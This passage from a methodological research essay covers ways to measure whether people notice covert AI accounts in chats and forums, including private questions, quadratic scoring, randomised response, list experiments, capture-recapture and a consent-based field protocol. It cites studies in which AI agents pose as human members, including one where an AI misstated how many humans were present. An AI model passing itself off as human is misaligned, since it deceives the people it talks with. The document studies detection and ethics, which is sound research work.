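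Which penalty to remove depends on whose reaction worries the participant. If Elif worries about offending the other gardeners, the researcher can keep her answer from them. If she worries about spoiling the study, that won't help, because the researcher will still read her answer. The researcher has to convince her that a "yes" is welcome. And if her employer runs the chatbot, she may not want any record of her opinion to exist.

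| Whom participants fear | What the researcher can do | Has anyone tried it on AI identity? |
|---|---|---|
| Their partner or other members | Collect answers privately | Yes, including Yan and colleagues |
| The researcher | Bring in an independent interviewer | Partly, in the *REALITYTEST* survey |
| The researcher | Say that doubts are welcome | Apparently not, though psychologists have tried it with other deceptions |
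| The researcher | Pay for accuracy with a quadratic score | Apparently not |
| Anyone who might see the record | Use randomised response | Apparently not, though others have tested it on voting and cheating |
| Anyone who might see the record | Use a list experiment | Apparently not, though others have tested it on voting |

### Keeping the answer from the partner

Asking participants privately after the chat whether they suspected an AI removes most of the social risk of an accusation. Their partner never sees the answer, no moderator can delete it, and they don't have to keep talking to someone they have just accused.

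Who or what asks a question affects how honestly people answer. In *More is not always better*, Höglinger and Jann describe a survey that asked university graduates about poor marks and compared their answers with the university's records. False denials were most common when an interviewer asked by telephone. They were less common online but still frequent, so removing the interviewer reduces the problem but doesn't solve it.

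*Who are you?* also describes a smaller experiment in which an AI imitated a particular person in a guessing game. The researchers falsely told two participants that they were playing with each other. They interviewed the participants afterwards, ended by asking whether they had suspected an AI, and then revealed the truth. Asking first was sensible because it kept hindsight out of the answers. But participants who had suspected an AI had to tell the research team directly that its deception had failed.

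### Making doubt welcome to the researcher

An interviewer from outside the team has less at stake. The *REALITYTEST* survey comes close to this. It asked people about encounters that the researchers had not staged, so participants could not spoil the survey by having noticed too much. About 300 participants described where they had been unsure whether they were dealing with an AI, what had made them suspicious, whether they had tried to find out, and whether they ever learned the answer. However, the researchers could not check whether the partners were humans or AIs.

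A covert experiment could combine the two advantages by having an independent organisation question the participants without knowing who had talked to a machine, then give the experimenters the answers without names. The organisation would have to tell participants this at the start, because the assurance can only help if they hear it.

A simpler option is to give permission in the question, for example: "Some people in this study had doubts about their partners and others had none. Both answers are useful to us. Your answer won't affect your payment, and we will keep your data either way." This addresses the worries that undergraduates most often gave for keeping quiet, which were ruining the study and losing credit. The promise has to be true, so the researcher can't then discard everyone who was suspicious. The drawback is that "doubts about their partners" hints at the deception, and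 some people will report doubts only because of that hint.

### Paying for an honest probability

A small payment for each correct accusation, like the one for the button described earlier, rewards Gus for accusing everybody. A quadratic score charges him for his mistakes. Each participant states a probability *r* that the partner is a machine. Let *x* be 1 if it is one and 0 if it isn't. The payment, in pounds, is

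1 − (r − x)²

Suppose that Elif privately thinks there is an 80% chance that Marta is a machine.

| Elif's stated probability | Payment if Marta is a machine | Payment if Marta is human | Average payment, by Elif's own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £0.00 | £1.00 | £0.20 |
| 0.5 | £0.75 | £0.75 | £0.75 |
| 0.8 | £0.96 | £0.36 | £0.84 |
| 1 | £1.00 | £0.00 | £0.80 |

She does best by stating 0.8, and the same holds for any belief. If her true probability is *p*, her average payment is

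p[1 − (r − 1)²] + (1 − p)(1 − r²) = 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²

Only the last term depends on what she says. It can never increase the payment, and it is zero exactly when *r* equals *p*.

The same formula gives people much less reason to report faint suspicions than strong ones, although faint ones count as noticing too. Someone who flatly denies a suspicion of strength *p* loses *p*² on average. Elif would lose 64 pence, which might outweigh some embarrassment. Dev, who thinks there is perhaps a 10% chance that Marta is a chatbot, would lose only one penny. Multiplying the stakes by 20 would raise Dev's loss to 20 pence, at a cost of up to £20 per participant.

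Cautious people may also give answers closer to 0.5, which pays 75 pence whatever the truth is. A researcher can reduce this problem by paying in lottery tickets for a fixed prize, so that a score of 0.84 means an 84% chance of winning. A participant whose only aim is to win should then answer honestly, however much they dislike risk.

The researcher should announce the payment only after the chat. Participants who hear about it beforehand will spend the conversation hunting for machines.

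### Hiding each person's answer

When any record is a risk, researchers can collect answers that reveal little about individuals and still estimate what share of the group was suspicious. *Randomised response* does this by adding chance to the answers. *Individual Deniability, Statistical Honesty* describes a version that surveyors used to ask farmers about leopards. Each farmer rolled a die that the surveyor couldn't see. Farmers who rolled a one had to say "yes", those who rolled a six had to say "no", and the rest told the truth.

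Suppose that participants in an AI study follow these rules for the question "Did you suspect that your partner was a machine?", and that 30% say "yes". The die produced about 16.7 percentage points of that. The remaining 13.3 points came from the two-thirds of participants who answered truthfully, so the share who were suspicious is

(0.30 − 1/6) ÷ (4/6) = 0.20

Forced answers protect participants less than they seem to. If 20% of participants are suspicious, someone who says "yes" has a 56% chance of being one of them. More forced answers would protect people better but make the estimate noisier.

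A *list experiment* adds other items instead of chance. The researcher randomly splits participants into two groups and asks each person only how many statements on a list are true of them. For Marta's chat, the list might be:

- I learned something about plants.
- I read some of the messages on a phone.
- I lost track of the conversation at some point.
- I disagreed with somebody's advice.

The other group sees the same list plus "I wondered whether one of the members was a machine." If the average count is 1.80 without that statement and 2.05 with it, the difference of 0.25 implies that 25% of people wondered. Nobody says which statements they counted. But a person who reports all five has admitted the suspicion, so the other four statements shouldn't all be true of nearly everyone.

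Both methods need many more participants than a direct question. Blair and colleagues calculate that if half the participants have the trait, a list experiment would need 28,000 people to be as precise as a direct question put to 2,000. The list experiment is less precise because only half the sample sees the sensitive item and the other items add noise. The difference in sample size is larger for rarer traits. The next table assumes that 20% of participants are suspicious, and uses the typical amount of noise that Blair and colleagues found in earlier list experiments.

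| Method | Standard error with 1,000 participants | Participants needed to match 1,000 honest direct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 1.3 points | 1,000 |
| Randomised response with a die | 2.2 points | About 3,000 |
| Double list experiment | 4.0 points | About 10,000 |
| List experiment | 5.7 points | About 20,000 |

In a double list experiment, everyone answers two lists and sees the sensitive statement in one of them, which roughly halves the variance.

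A direct question can therefore be the better choice even when some people lie. Blair and colleagues calculate that with 1,000 participants, a list experiment is usually more accurate only if lying shifts the direct answers by more than 5.5 percentage points. Suppose that half of those who notice an AI deny it. If 40% noticed, the direct question undercounts them by 20 points, so a list experiment would usually be more accurate. If 5% noticed, the undercount is only 2.5 points, which is less than the error the list's noise would usually add.

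List experiments are even worse at comparing groups, which studies of covert AI need to do. Blair and colleagues show that a list experiment with 2,000 participants can reliably detect only differences of more than 20 points between two groups. In Yan and colleagues' study, participants called AI teammates machines only four points more often than they called human teammates machines.

### When hidden answers go wrong

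Researchers can test these methods properly only when they know the truth. In *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro used a 2011 Mississippi referendum on whether to declare that life begins at conception. Many voters seem to have been unwilling to admit that they had opposed it. The researchers telephoned people in 19 counties who had voted in that election and compared their answers with the official count.

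| Method | Share who voted "no" |
|---|---|
| Direct question | 40% |
| List experiment | 44% |
| Randomised response | 63% |
| Official count | 65% |

These simple estimates leave out people who gave no answer, who were 19% for the direct question, 13% for randomised response and about 2% for the list. The list experiment also failed a statistical check on its assumptions, because its results implied a negative share of people with one combination of answers. Adding the sensitive item may have changed how people counted the other items.

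Randomised response did much worse when Höglinger and Jann tested it online. They had about 6,000 people play one of two dice games for a $2 bonus and later asked them whether they had cheated. In one game, players predicted a roll in private, so nobody could catch a cheat. The researchers could still estimate from the odds that about a quarter of the players had cheated. Only 10% of the cheats confessed when asked directly, and randomised response did no better. In the other game, where the software recorded each roll, randomised response gave a slightly negative estimate of cheating, because some players refused to give the incriminating answer when the instructions told them to.

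*When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth* (Vosgerau, 2018) reports nine experiments that help explain such refusals. People worried that an innocent answer would look like an admission. The problem disappeared when the behaviour was desirable, or when the researchers merely presented it as desirable.

That may also explain the success in Mississippi. Voters there tossed a coin, and those who got heads had to say "yes", which was the respectable answer, so nobody had to make a false confession. But a "no" gave the voter no protection, since only someone who had tossed tails and hadn't voted for the measure should have said it. The voters also had a practice round and an interviewer to explain the procedure, so the wording of the forced answer may not be the only reason the method worked.

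A study of covert AI could copy this by asking "Did you believe throughout that your partners were all human?" and telling people who toss heads to say "yes". Nobody would have to accuse a person they trusted. This would suit participants who dislike making accusations, but it wouldn't protect an employee who could get into trouble for being suspicious, because every "no" would reveal real suspicion.

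Trust is a further difficulty. De Schrijver (2012), in *Sample survey on sensitive topics*, compared the forced-answer method with one that randomly gives some people an unrelated question. Participants understood the forced-answer method better, but they had little trust in either. People who have just learned that a study may have lied to them about their partner might trust such methods even less.

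The method that finds the most suspicion isn't necessarily the most accurate, as Höglinger and Jann show. They also tried the "crosswise" method, in which people say only whether their answers to a sensitive question and a harmless one are the same. It found more cheating than any other method, and nearly 30% of the cheats in the private game admitted it. But it also labelled about 11% of the honest players as cheats, probably because some people misunderstood it. If 2% of forum members had noticed a bot and all of them said so, the same error rate would raise the estimate to about 13%. Wolter and Diekmann, in *False Positives and the “More-Is-Better” Assumption in Sensitive Question Research*, warn of the same danger for list experiments.

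Researchers could run a similar test for AI identity. They would tell some participants beforehand that their partner was an AI, as psychologists have done with other deceptions, then randomly assign everyone to a direct question, a quadratic payment, a die or a list. The best method would most often identify the informed group without attributing the same knowledge to the others. Until someone runs this test, a direct private question with a clear promise about payment is probably the best default, because it is cheap and its errors are easier to understand.

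### Choosing the words and the answers

"Did you realise that your partner was an AI?" gives the secret away. A checklist is less revealing. It might ask whether participants had thought, at any point, that a member of the chat:

- was distracted or in a hurry
- was using a translator
- was copying text from a website
- was a computer program
- was working for the researchers
- was two people sharing one account

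The last item is a decoy. If nobody shared an account but 8% of participants tick that box, a similar share may be ticking "computer program" without much thought. This correction is only rough, because machines come to mind more easily than shared accounts. As far as we know, nobody has tested such a checklist on AI identity.

The answer options matter as well. Yan and colleagues offered "not sure" alongside "human" and "AI", so people didn't have to invent an opinion. But someone may choose "not sure" after worrying about Kevin for ten minutes, or because they hadn't thought about it before seeing the question. Adding the option "I hadn't thought about it" would separate people who had noticed something from those who hadn't.

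Participants should rate their partner before they give a verdict, as Yan and colleagues' participants did. If the verdict came first, people might adjust their ratings to fit it. If participants rate the chance that their partner is a machine from 0 to 100%, the researcher can also report how many went above 10, 50 and 90%, so readers don't have to accept one definition of noticing.

*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) describes a questionnaire that showed participants what they and their partner had written in each of several rounds, then asked whether the partner was human, AI or "not sure". This avoids relying on a vague impression of the whole session, but people may notice something on rereading that they missed at the time. The questionnaire also asked how far AI had led the group's final answer, which would have told anyone who saw that question first that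 AI was involved.

### Measuring suspicion of humans

People also suspect humans of being AI, so a count of suspicious participants means little without human partners for comparison. In *AI-human hybrid conversations* (Chakraborty, You and Banerjee, 2026), 221 students discussed Thanksgiving in nine online threads over four days. Three threads contained only people, three included ordinary AI agents, and three included AI agents with invented personalities. The agents had the same kind of display names as the students. Everyone had read on the consent form that AI might take part.

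| Thread | Students who thought that someone was an AI |
|---|---|
| Humans only | 61% |
| With ordinary AI agents | 66% |
| With AI agents that had personalities | 64% |

Without the human-only threads for comparison, a reader might have concluded that two-thirds of the students had detected the AI. The comparison gives little sign that they did, but only about 70 students in each condition answered, so the true difference between the first two rows could be as large as 20 points.

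The question also asked about anyone in the discussion, and the threads had about 25 students each. If a student had a 4% chance of suspecting any one of 24 human classmates, independently of the others, the chance of suspecting at least one would be

1 − 0.96²⁴ = 0.62

The human-only threads produced almost exactly that. Very slight suspicion of each person can thus add up to a large figure for the group. Asking about one named partner avoids this and lets a researcher calculate a hit rate and a false alarm rate.

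Careless answers can also inflate suspicion of humans, so it helps to identify inattentive participants. *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* did this by asking participants for their own display name.

### Does asking create the suspicion?

A critic can object that all these methods put the idea of a machine into people's heads. Someone who never doubted Kevin reads "human, AI or not sure?", remembers that Kevin replied quickly, and ticks "AI". The study then reports a suspicion that was prompted by its own question.

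The objection is partly right, and it may help explain why Yan and colleagues' participants called 28% of their human teammates AI. Repeated questions would be worse, because people would start looking for machines between questions. *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026) suggests how much this can change the way people chat. Middle school students tried to spot AIs in a group chat on two days. Random messages fell from 37.7% of the total on the first day to 9.0% on the second, while the share the researchers coded as "meta" rose from 3.0% to 15.4%. One student asked how many people were in the chat, and the AI answered six, although the students knew that only three were human. These students' task was to find the AI, and they had practice by the second day, so a single question after a chat would surely change people less.

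Each participant should answer only one question about machines, so that one question can't influence the answer to another. A researcher who wants to use both an open question ("Did anything seem odd?") and a specific one can give them to different people. This needs more participants than asking everyone every question, but comparing the groups shows how much suspicion the specific wording adds.

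The researcher should also randomly assign people to be asked after five minutes, after ten minutes or at the end. If suspicion of the AI rises from 10% to 30% over that time while suspicion of human partners stays at 10%, something in the AI's messages is probably causing the increase. The question can't be causing it, because no participant has seen it before. Anything participants write after answering has to be analysed separately.

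Finally, the study should never ask some participants the question. If they write the same kinds of messages and leave as often as people who answered it halfway through the conversation, the question probably didn't disturb the conversation much. This comparison can't show whether the question prompted the answers, because the participants who weren't asked gave none.

Comparing AI partners with human ones helps correct for suspicion that the question itself creates. Suppose 20% of people had suspected an AI partner before the question and 5% a human one, and the question leads a quarter of everyone else to say "machine". The study would find 40% for AIs and about 29% for humans. Both figures are far too high, but the difference of 11 points is fairly close to the true difference of 15. The comparison works only if the question arouses about the same amount of new suspicion about both kinds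 of partner. If it makes people think back and recognise the AI's odd phrasing for the first time, the difference will include some detection that the question prompted. Asking "Had this crossed your mind before you read this question?" may help, although people can misremember that too.

Researchers already use private questions, "not sure" options and human partners in studies of AI identity. Random timing and a group that is never asked the question still seem to be proposals. They require more participants and a decision before the study begins, but no new technology.

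## How can a field study measure how often suspicion is voiced?

To measure the voicing rate, *v*, on a live forum, a study needs to find out how many readers suspected a machine and how many of those same readers said so where a researcher could see it. Asking readers privately can provide the first figure.

### Accounts that readers are supposed to spot

The simplest approach is to plant an account that hardly anyone could mistake for a person. It might answer every post within two seconds, day and night, and sometimes begin with "As a language model". Suppose that 1,000 people read its comments. The researcher privately surveys a random sample of them, and 60% say they suspected a machine. In the threads, 30 readers (3%) say so publicly. Then

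v = 0.03 ÷ 0.60 = 0.05

With only 30 public remarks, chance alone could put *v* anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.07, however many readers answer the survey.

The researcher could use this *v* to interpret silence about a subtler account. If 2,000 people read that account's comments and nobody objects, the earlier formula, 3 ÷ (N × v), gives an upper limit of 3% for the noticing rate. That limit is probably too low, because people are surer about an obvious bot, while a subtle account leaves most of them with a hunch. Elif, for example, speaks up in front of the group only when she is nearly certain. If *v* for the subtle account is really 0.01, up to 15% of its readers could have noticed.

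Asking readers how sure they were allows a rough correction. Suppose that 8% of those who were more than 90% sure said so publicly, along with 2% of those who were 50 to 90% sure and nobody else. If the people who noticed the obvious account split evenly between the two surer groups, *v* is 0.05. If 10% of those who notice a subtle account are nearly certain, 30% are fairly sure and 60% have only a hunch, *v* is

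0.10 × 0.08 + 0.30 × 0.02 = 0.014

A researcher who can survey the subtle account's readers can estimate the noticing rate from their answers, so the corrected *v* is mainly useful for other studies on the same forum that have only a public record.

The study could also underestimate *v*, because readers may think an obvious bot isn't worth mentioning or may stay quiet once one person has remarked on it. Planting several accounts, some more obvious than others, would show whether *v* rises with certainty.

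### What readers say about real people

To measure false alarms, the study also needs accounts known to belong to people. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) analyses a five-day experiment on a purpose-built social network with 225 human accounts and 80 bots. The participants had consented, and each day they could privately report accounts they suspected of being bots, with a bonus for accuracy. They reported 42 of the bots at least once, but also 35 of the humans. Of the 30 accounts reported exactly once, 14 were bots.

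No one reported the other 38 bots, even though reporting was private and paid. But participants may never have looked at some of them, because each group of 20 bots began with only five active and kept the rest in reserve. Similarly, only 86 of the 225 human participants ever became active. If all 35 suspected humans were among those 86, participants suspected 41% of the people they could have met, compared with 16% of all human accounts. A field study therefore needs a record of who saw each account, which the Botometer logs lacked.

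False alarms can also become more common during a study. Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, examined r/RealOrAI, a Reddit forum where members judge whether pictures, videos and other media are real. Among posts with a known answer, members collectively judged 95 of 119 AI-generated items to be AI, but also 55 of 166 real ones. The odds of misjudging a real item rose by about 16% a month over roughly a year. These members were looking for fakes, so their error rates don't apply to comments on an ordinary forum, but the trend is a good reason to run human and AI accounts in the same weeks and on the same topics.

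Comparing the AI account with human accounts can change the estimate of *v* a lot. If 10% of readers privately suspect a comparable human account, and 2% publicly call its owner a bot, mostly as an insult, then the obvious AI account drew 50 percentage points more suspicion but only one point more public remarks. That puts *v* at about 0.02, less than half the first estimate.

Researchers should also count accusers instead of accusations. In the data that Assenmacher and colleagues collected from Twitter, one user directly called 747 other users bots in 1,344 tweets.

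### Making doubts cheaper to report

A researcher can use a planted account to estimate *v* under a forum's existing rules, but this doesn't show whether those rules, or the fear of giving offence, keep people quiet. To find out, the researcher can make it easier to voice suspicion in some randomly chosen threads and compare the reports there with those in the other threads.

A "report AI" button also makes people think about machines, so the researcher should give everyone the same reminder. In every thread, moderators post a note asking members not to speculate publicly about whether someone is a machine. In a random half of the threads, the note also says that members can report such suspicions through a private form. The invented figures below count everyone who voiced suspicion in any way.

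| People voicing suspicion, per 1,000 readers | Without the form | With the form | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI account | 10 | 60 | 50 |
| Human account | 5 | 25 | 20 |

Some people will report anyone when reporting is easy, which would explain the increase of 20 for the human account. The AI account's increase was larger by 30 per 1,000, so some readers had probably noticed something about the AI and kept it to themselves. The AI account drew 5 more reports per 1,000 than the human one without the form and 35 more with it, so the ordinary channels captured about a seventh of the suspicion that the form did. Since some people with doubts won't use a form either, *v* in the ordinary channels is probably no higher than about 0.14.

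Moderators could instead lift the rule against accusations in some threads. That would be closer to how forums work, but one accusation could make other readers suspicious, and real people would see themselves accused. The private form avoids both problems.

### Moderators' records

The researcher also needs reports to moderators and comments that were removed. *Reddit Conversation Laboratory* describes free software for running experiments with chatbots on Reddit. The software can retrieve removed comments from moderators' logs if the moderators give its account the necessary access.

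Its example settings collect moderation records once a day. That would miss a remark like Femi's, which she deleted herself after an hour. Researchers would have to save the threads every few minutes to catch it. Reports can also be ambiguous, because a member may tick a rule that covers AI content along with other things. Two people who don't know which accounts are AI should classify the ambiguous ones.

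### Estimating how many people noticed

Suppose that 40 readers privately flag an account, 10 remark on it publicly, and 5 of them do both. That makes 45 people. Half of those who made a remark also flagged the account. If half of everyone who noticed did so, the 40 flags imply that 80 people noticed:

40 × 10 ÷ 5 = 80

Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way. With fish, for example, they catch and mark some, release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked. This *capture-recapture* method works only if being in the first catch doesn't change a fish's chance of being in the second. On the forum, this means that people who make public remarks must be as likely to flag the account as others who noticed.

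They usually won't be. Let *φ* be how many times likelier people who remark publicly are to flag the account than the others who noticed it. Applied to these numbers, a formula in Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2023), *On some pitfalls of the log-linear modeling framework for capture-recapture studies*, becomes

number who noticed = 10 + 70φ

If *φ* is 1, 80 people noticed. If it is 2, 150 did, and if it is 0.5, only the 45 known people did. As Zhang and colleagues stress, every possible value of *φ* fits the counts equally well, so we can't tell from the counts which one is right.

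On most forums *φ* is probably above 1. Outspoken members and frequent visitors are more likely to use both channels, while people who never complain use neither. Moderators can add to the overlap by replying to a public remark with "please use the form". Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014), in *Recapture or Precapture?*, compare such referrals to setting aside some fish from one catch and counting them in the next. Each of these effects makes the method underestimate how many people noticed, and so overestimate *v*. The error reverses if people who have flagged an account feel they have done enough and don't mention it in the thread.

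A third channel helps less than one might expect. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review, strongly recommends at least three sources, because with only two, one can't tell how far they depend on each other. But Jones and colleagues had three lists of problem drug users in England, with 192,551 people on at least one of them, and the total was still uncertain. Four statistical models fitted the lists perfectly, yet their estimates ranged from 288,000 to 927,000.

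A better solution is to survey readers at random. Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025) use a random sample as the second list in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*, since a person's chance of selection can't depend on whether they appear on the first. Suppose 2,000 people read the account's comments, and 45 flagged it or remarked on it. The researcher questions 200 readers at random, and 20 say they suspected a machine, including four of the 45. The other 16 represent about 160 readers, and adding the 45 gives about 205 people who noticed. Only 10 of the 205 said so publicly, which makes *v* about 0.05. The estimate of 80 would have made it 0.125.

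This method assumes the survey identifies every case correctly. Doerfler and colleagues could rely on staff who checked the medical records of 200 cancer patients, but nobody keeps a record of private suspicions. If some readers deny having been suspicious, the estimate will still be too low.

### A worked protocol

One study can combine these methods. The sample sizes below are meant to detect the pattern in the table of invented figures.

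1. A forum's moderators invite members to a study of how people judge one another online. The consent form says that some accounts belong to the study, that some may be automated, and that the researchers will explain the details at the end.
2. The researchers randomly divide 1,200 volunteers into 48 groups of 25. Each group has its own section of the forum, and the usual rules apply.
3. Each group discusses eight threads. Four include a subtle AI account and four include a human who works with the researchers, in random order.
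4. Every group sees the note about not speculating publicly. A random 24 groups also get the private form.
5. After the eighth thread, a random half of the volunteers privately state how likely they think it is that one particular study account is a machine. They then leave the study.
6. The other half discuss two more threads with an obvious AI account, then answer the same question about it. This account comes last so that it can't put people on their guard against the subtle ones.

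Recruitment is feasible on a large forum. In *Taming Toxic Talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) invited Reddit users who had posted toxic comments to talk to a chatbot, and about 12% agreed. At that rate, a field study would need to invite 10,000 members to recruit about 1,200.

For the main analysis, the researchers calculate how much more often each group reported the subtle AI accounts than the human ones. They then compare the average difference in the 24 groups with a form to the average in the other 24. In each half of the study, 600 people read four threads of each kind, which gives 2,400 chances to report each kind of account. Because each person counts four times and people can influence one another, it is safer to treat these as about 1,200 independent chances, but that figure is a guess that a pilot study should check. If the true rates match the table, the researchers would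 detect the extra 30 reports per 1,000 about nine times out of ten.

| Private answers | Effect of the form | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| More suspicion of subtle AIs than of humans | Reports of AIs rise more | People noticed, and the cost of speaking up kept some quiet |
| More suspicion of subtle AIs than of humans | Reports of both rise equally | People noticed but didn't care enough to report it, or didn't trust the form |
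| Equal suspicion of both | Reports of both rise equally | People couldn't tell the difference, so silence wasn't hiding detection |

The result in the last row would be evidence against suppression, as long as people used the form to report the obvious account. If they didn't, the form may not have worked. If reports of both kinds of account rose by 20 per 1,000, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two increases would extend about 15 per 1,000 either side of zero. The researchers could say that the form had uncovered hidden detection by at most about 1.5% of readers.

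The study would measure *v* itself less precisely. About 300 people would see the obvious account without having the form. If 3% of them spoke up, the estimate would rest on nine people, and *v* could be from about 0.02 to 0.09. Narrowing that range to 0.03 to 0.07 would take about 1,000 such readers, perhaps from several similar forums.

### Consent and false accusations

Members who consent to the study know that some accounts may be automated, and they may also be more outspoken than other members. Both differences would probably raise *v* and so make silence on the ordinary forum look more informative than it is.

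Running the study in secret would avoid this, but the reaction to the Zurich experiment shows why few communities would accept it. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist quoted by Retraction Watch, rejected the idea that deceiving people without consent is "low risk". In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst says that research participants provide a service and so must know the risks, even when they are low. *Reddit Conversation Laboratory* advises being very wary of bots that pose as humans, seeking consent where possible, and otherwise working with an ethics board to reduce harm.

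Formal guidance is older than the current technology. In an August 2026 announcement, AoIR, an association of internet researchers, traces its ethical guidelines from 2002 to version 3.0, from 2019. Version 3.0 addresses AI but came out three years before ChatGPT. Researchers can also ask the community. In *Public attitudes towards social media field experiments*, Straub, Burton and colleagues argue that public opinion should inform the guidelines that review boards use. In *Stop digital platforms treating people as lab rats*, Straub writes that nearly 40% of users consider transparency the most important aspect of such experiments, ahead of their purpose. Moderators could publish the protocol, without saying which accounts are AI, and let members comment before the study begins.

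The posts can also be harmless. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025) criticises the Zurich researchers for exposing people to AI content designed to shape their opinions. If a study only tests whether people notice an AI account, the account can talk about films and doesn't need to invent a trauma.

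Moderators have to agree to the study, because they control the rules and the records. But a moderator who knows which accounts are AI might treat complaints about them differently, so one person who doesn't moderate the study's sections should keep the list of AI accounts. Reports and removed comments are not public, and *Reddit Conversation Laboratory* advises extra caution with the data of people who haven't consented. For the rest of the forum, moderators could supply counts without names. The researchers should publish only totals, since anyone can find a comment's author by searching for its text.

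Encouraging people to report their doubts can also hurt real members. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) describes a professor who was falsely accused of using AI to write emails. The professor thought being autistic was the reason, and said autistic people often face such accusations. An autistic student who faced a similar accusation described her writing as "formulaic".

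The protocol can limit this harm. Reports go only to the researchers, who delete any that concern ordinary members and never pass them to moderators. The people who run the human study accounts have agreed that others may suspect them. At the end, the researchers tell participants which accounts were human and how many people wrongly suspected them. Otherwise, participants may leave overconfident in their suspicions. La Gatta and colleagues' participants received no such feedback, and their accuracy didn't measurably improve over the five days.

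### What a paper could say

Most covert studies won't include all this, but researchers can still say exactly what they searched. They should quote the forum's rules and give the dates when they applied, because rules differ between forums and change quickly. Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues (2024) found in *AI Rules?* that 1.2% of the Reddit forums they followed had rules about AI in November 2024, more than twice the share in July 2023. Among the largest 1% of forums, 17% had such rules.

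For an invented study with 2,000 readers and the imprecise *v* from the protocol, a paper could say:

> We searched every reply to the AI accounts' comments between 1 March and 30 April, including replies that moderators removed, and every report that members sent to moderators. We could not search private messages or replies that members deleted within five minutes. The forum's rules prohibited calling other members bots. According to the site's logs, 2,000 people opened at least one of the threads. We found no one who voiced suspicion. In a separate test on this forum, between 2% and 9% of people who suspected an obvious machine said so. At the 2% rate, up to 7.5% of readers, or 150 people, could have noticed our accounts without any of them saying so in the records we searched. The figure could be higher, because people may be less willing to voice doubts about a subtle account.

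Authors who haven't measured *v* could replace the last three sentences with "We do not know how often members of this forum voice such suspicions, so we cannot estimate how many readers noticed."
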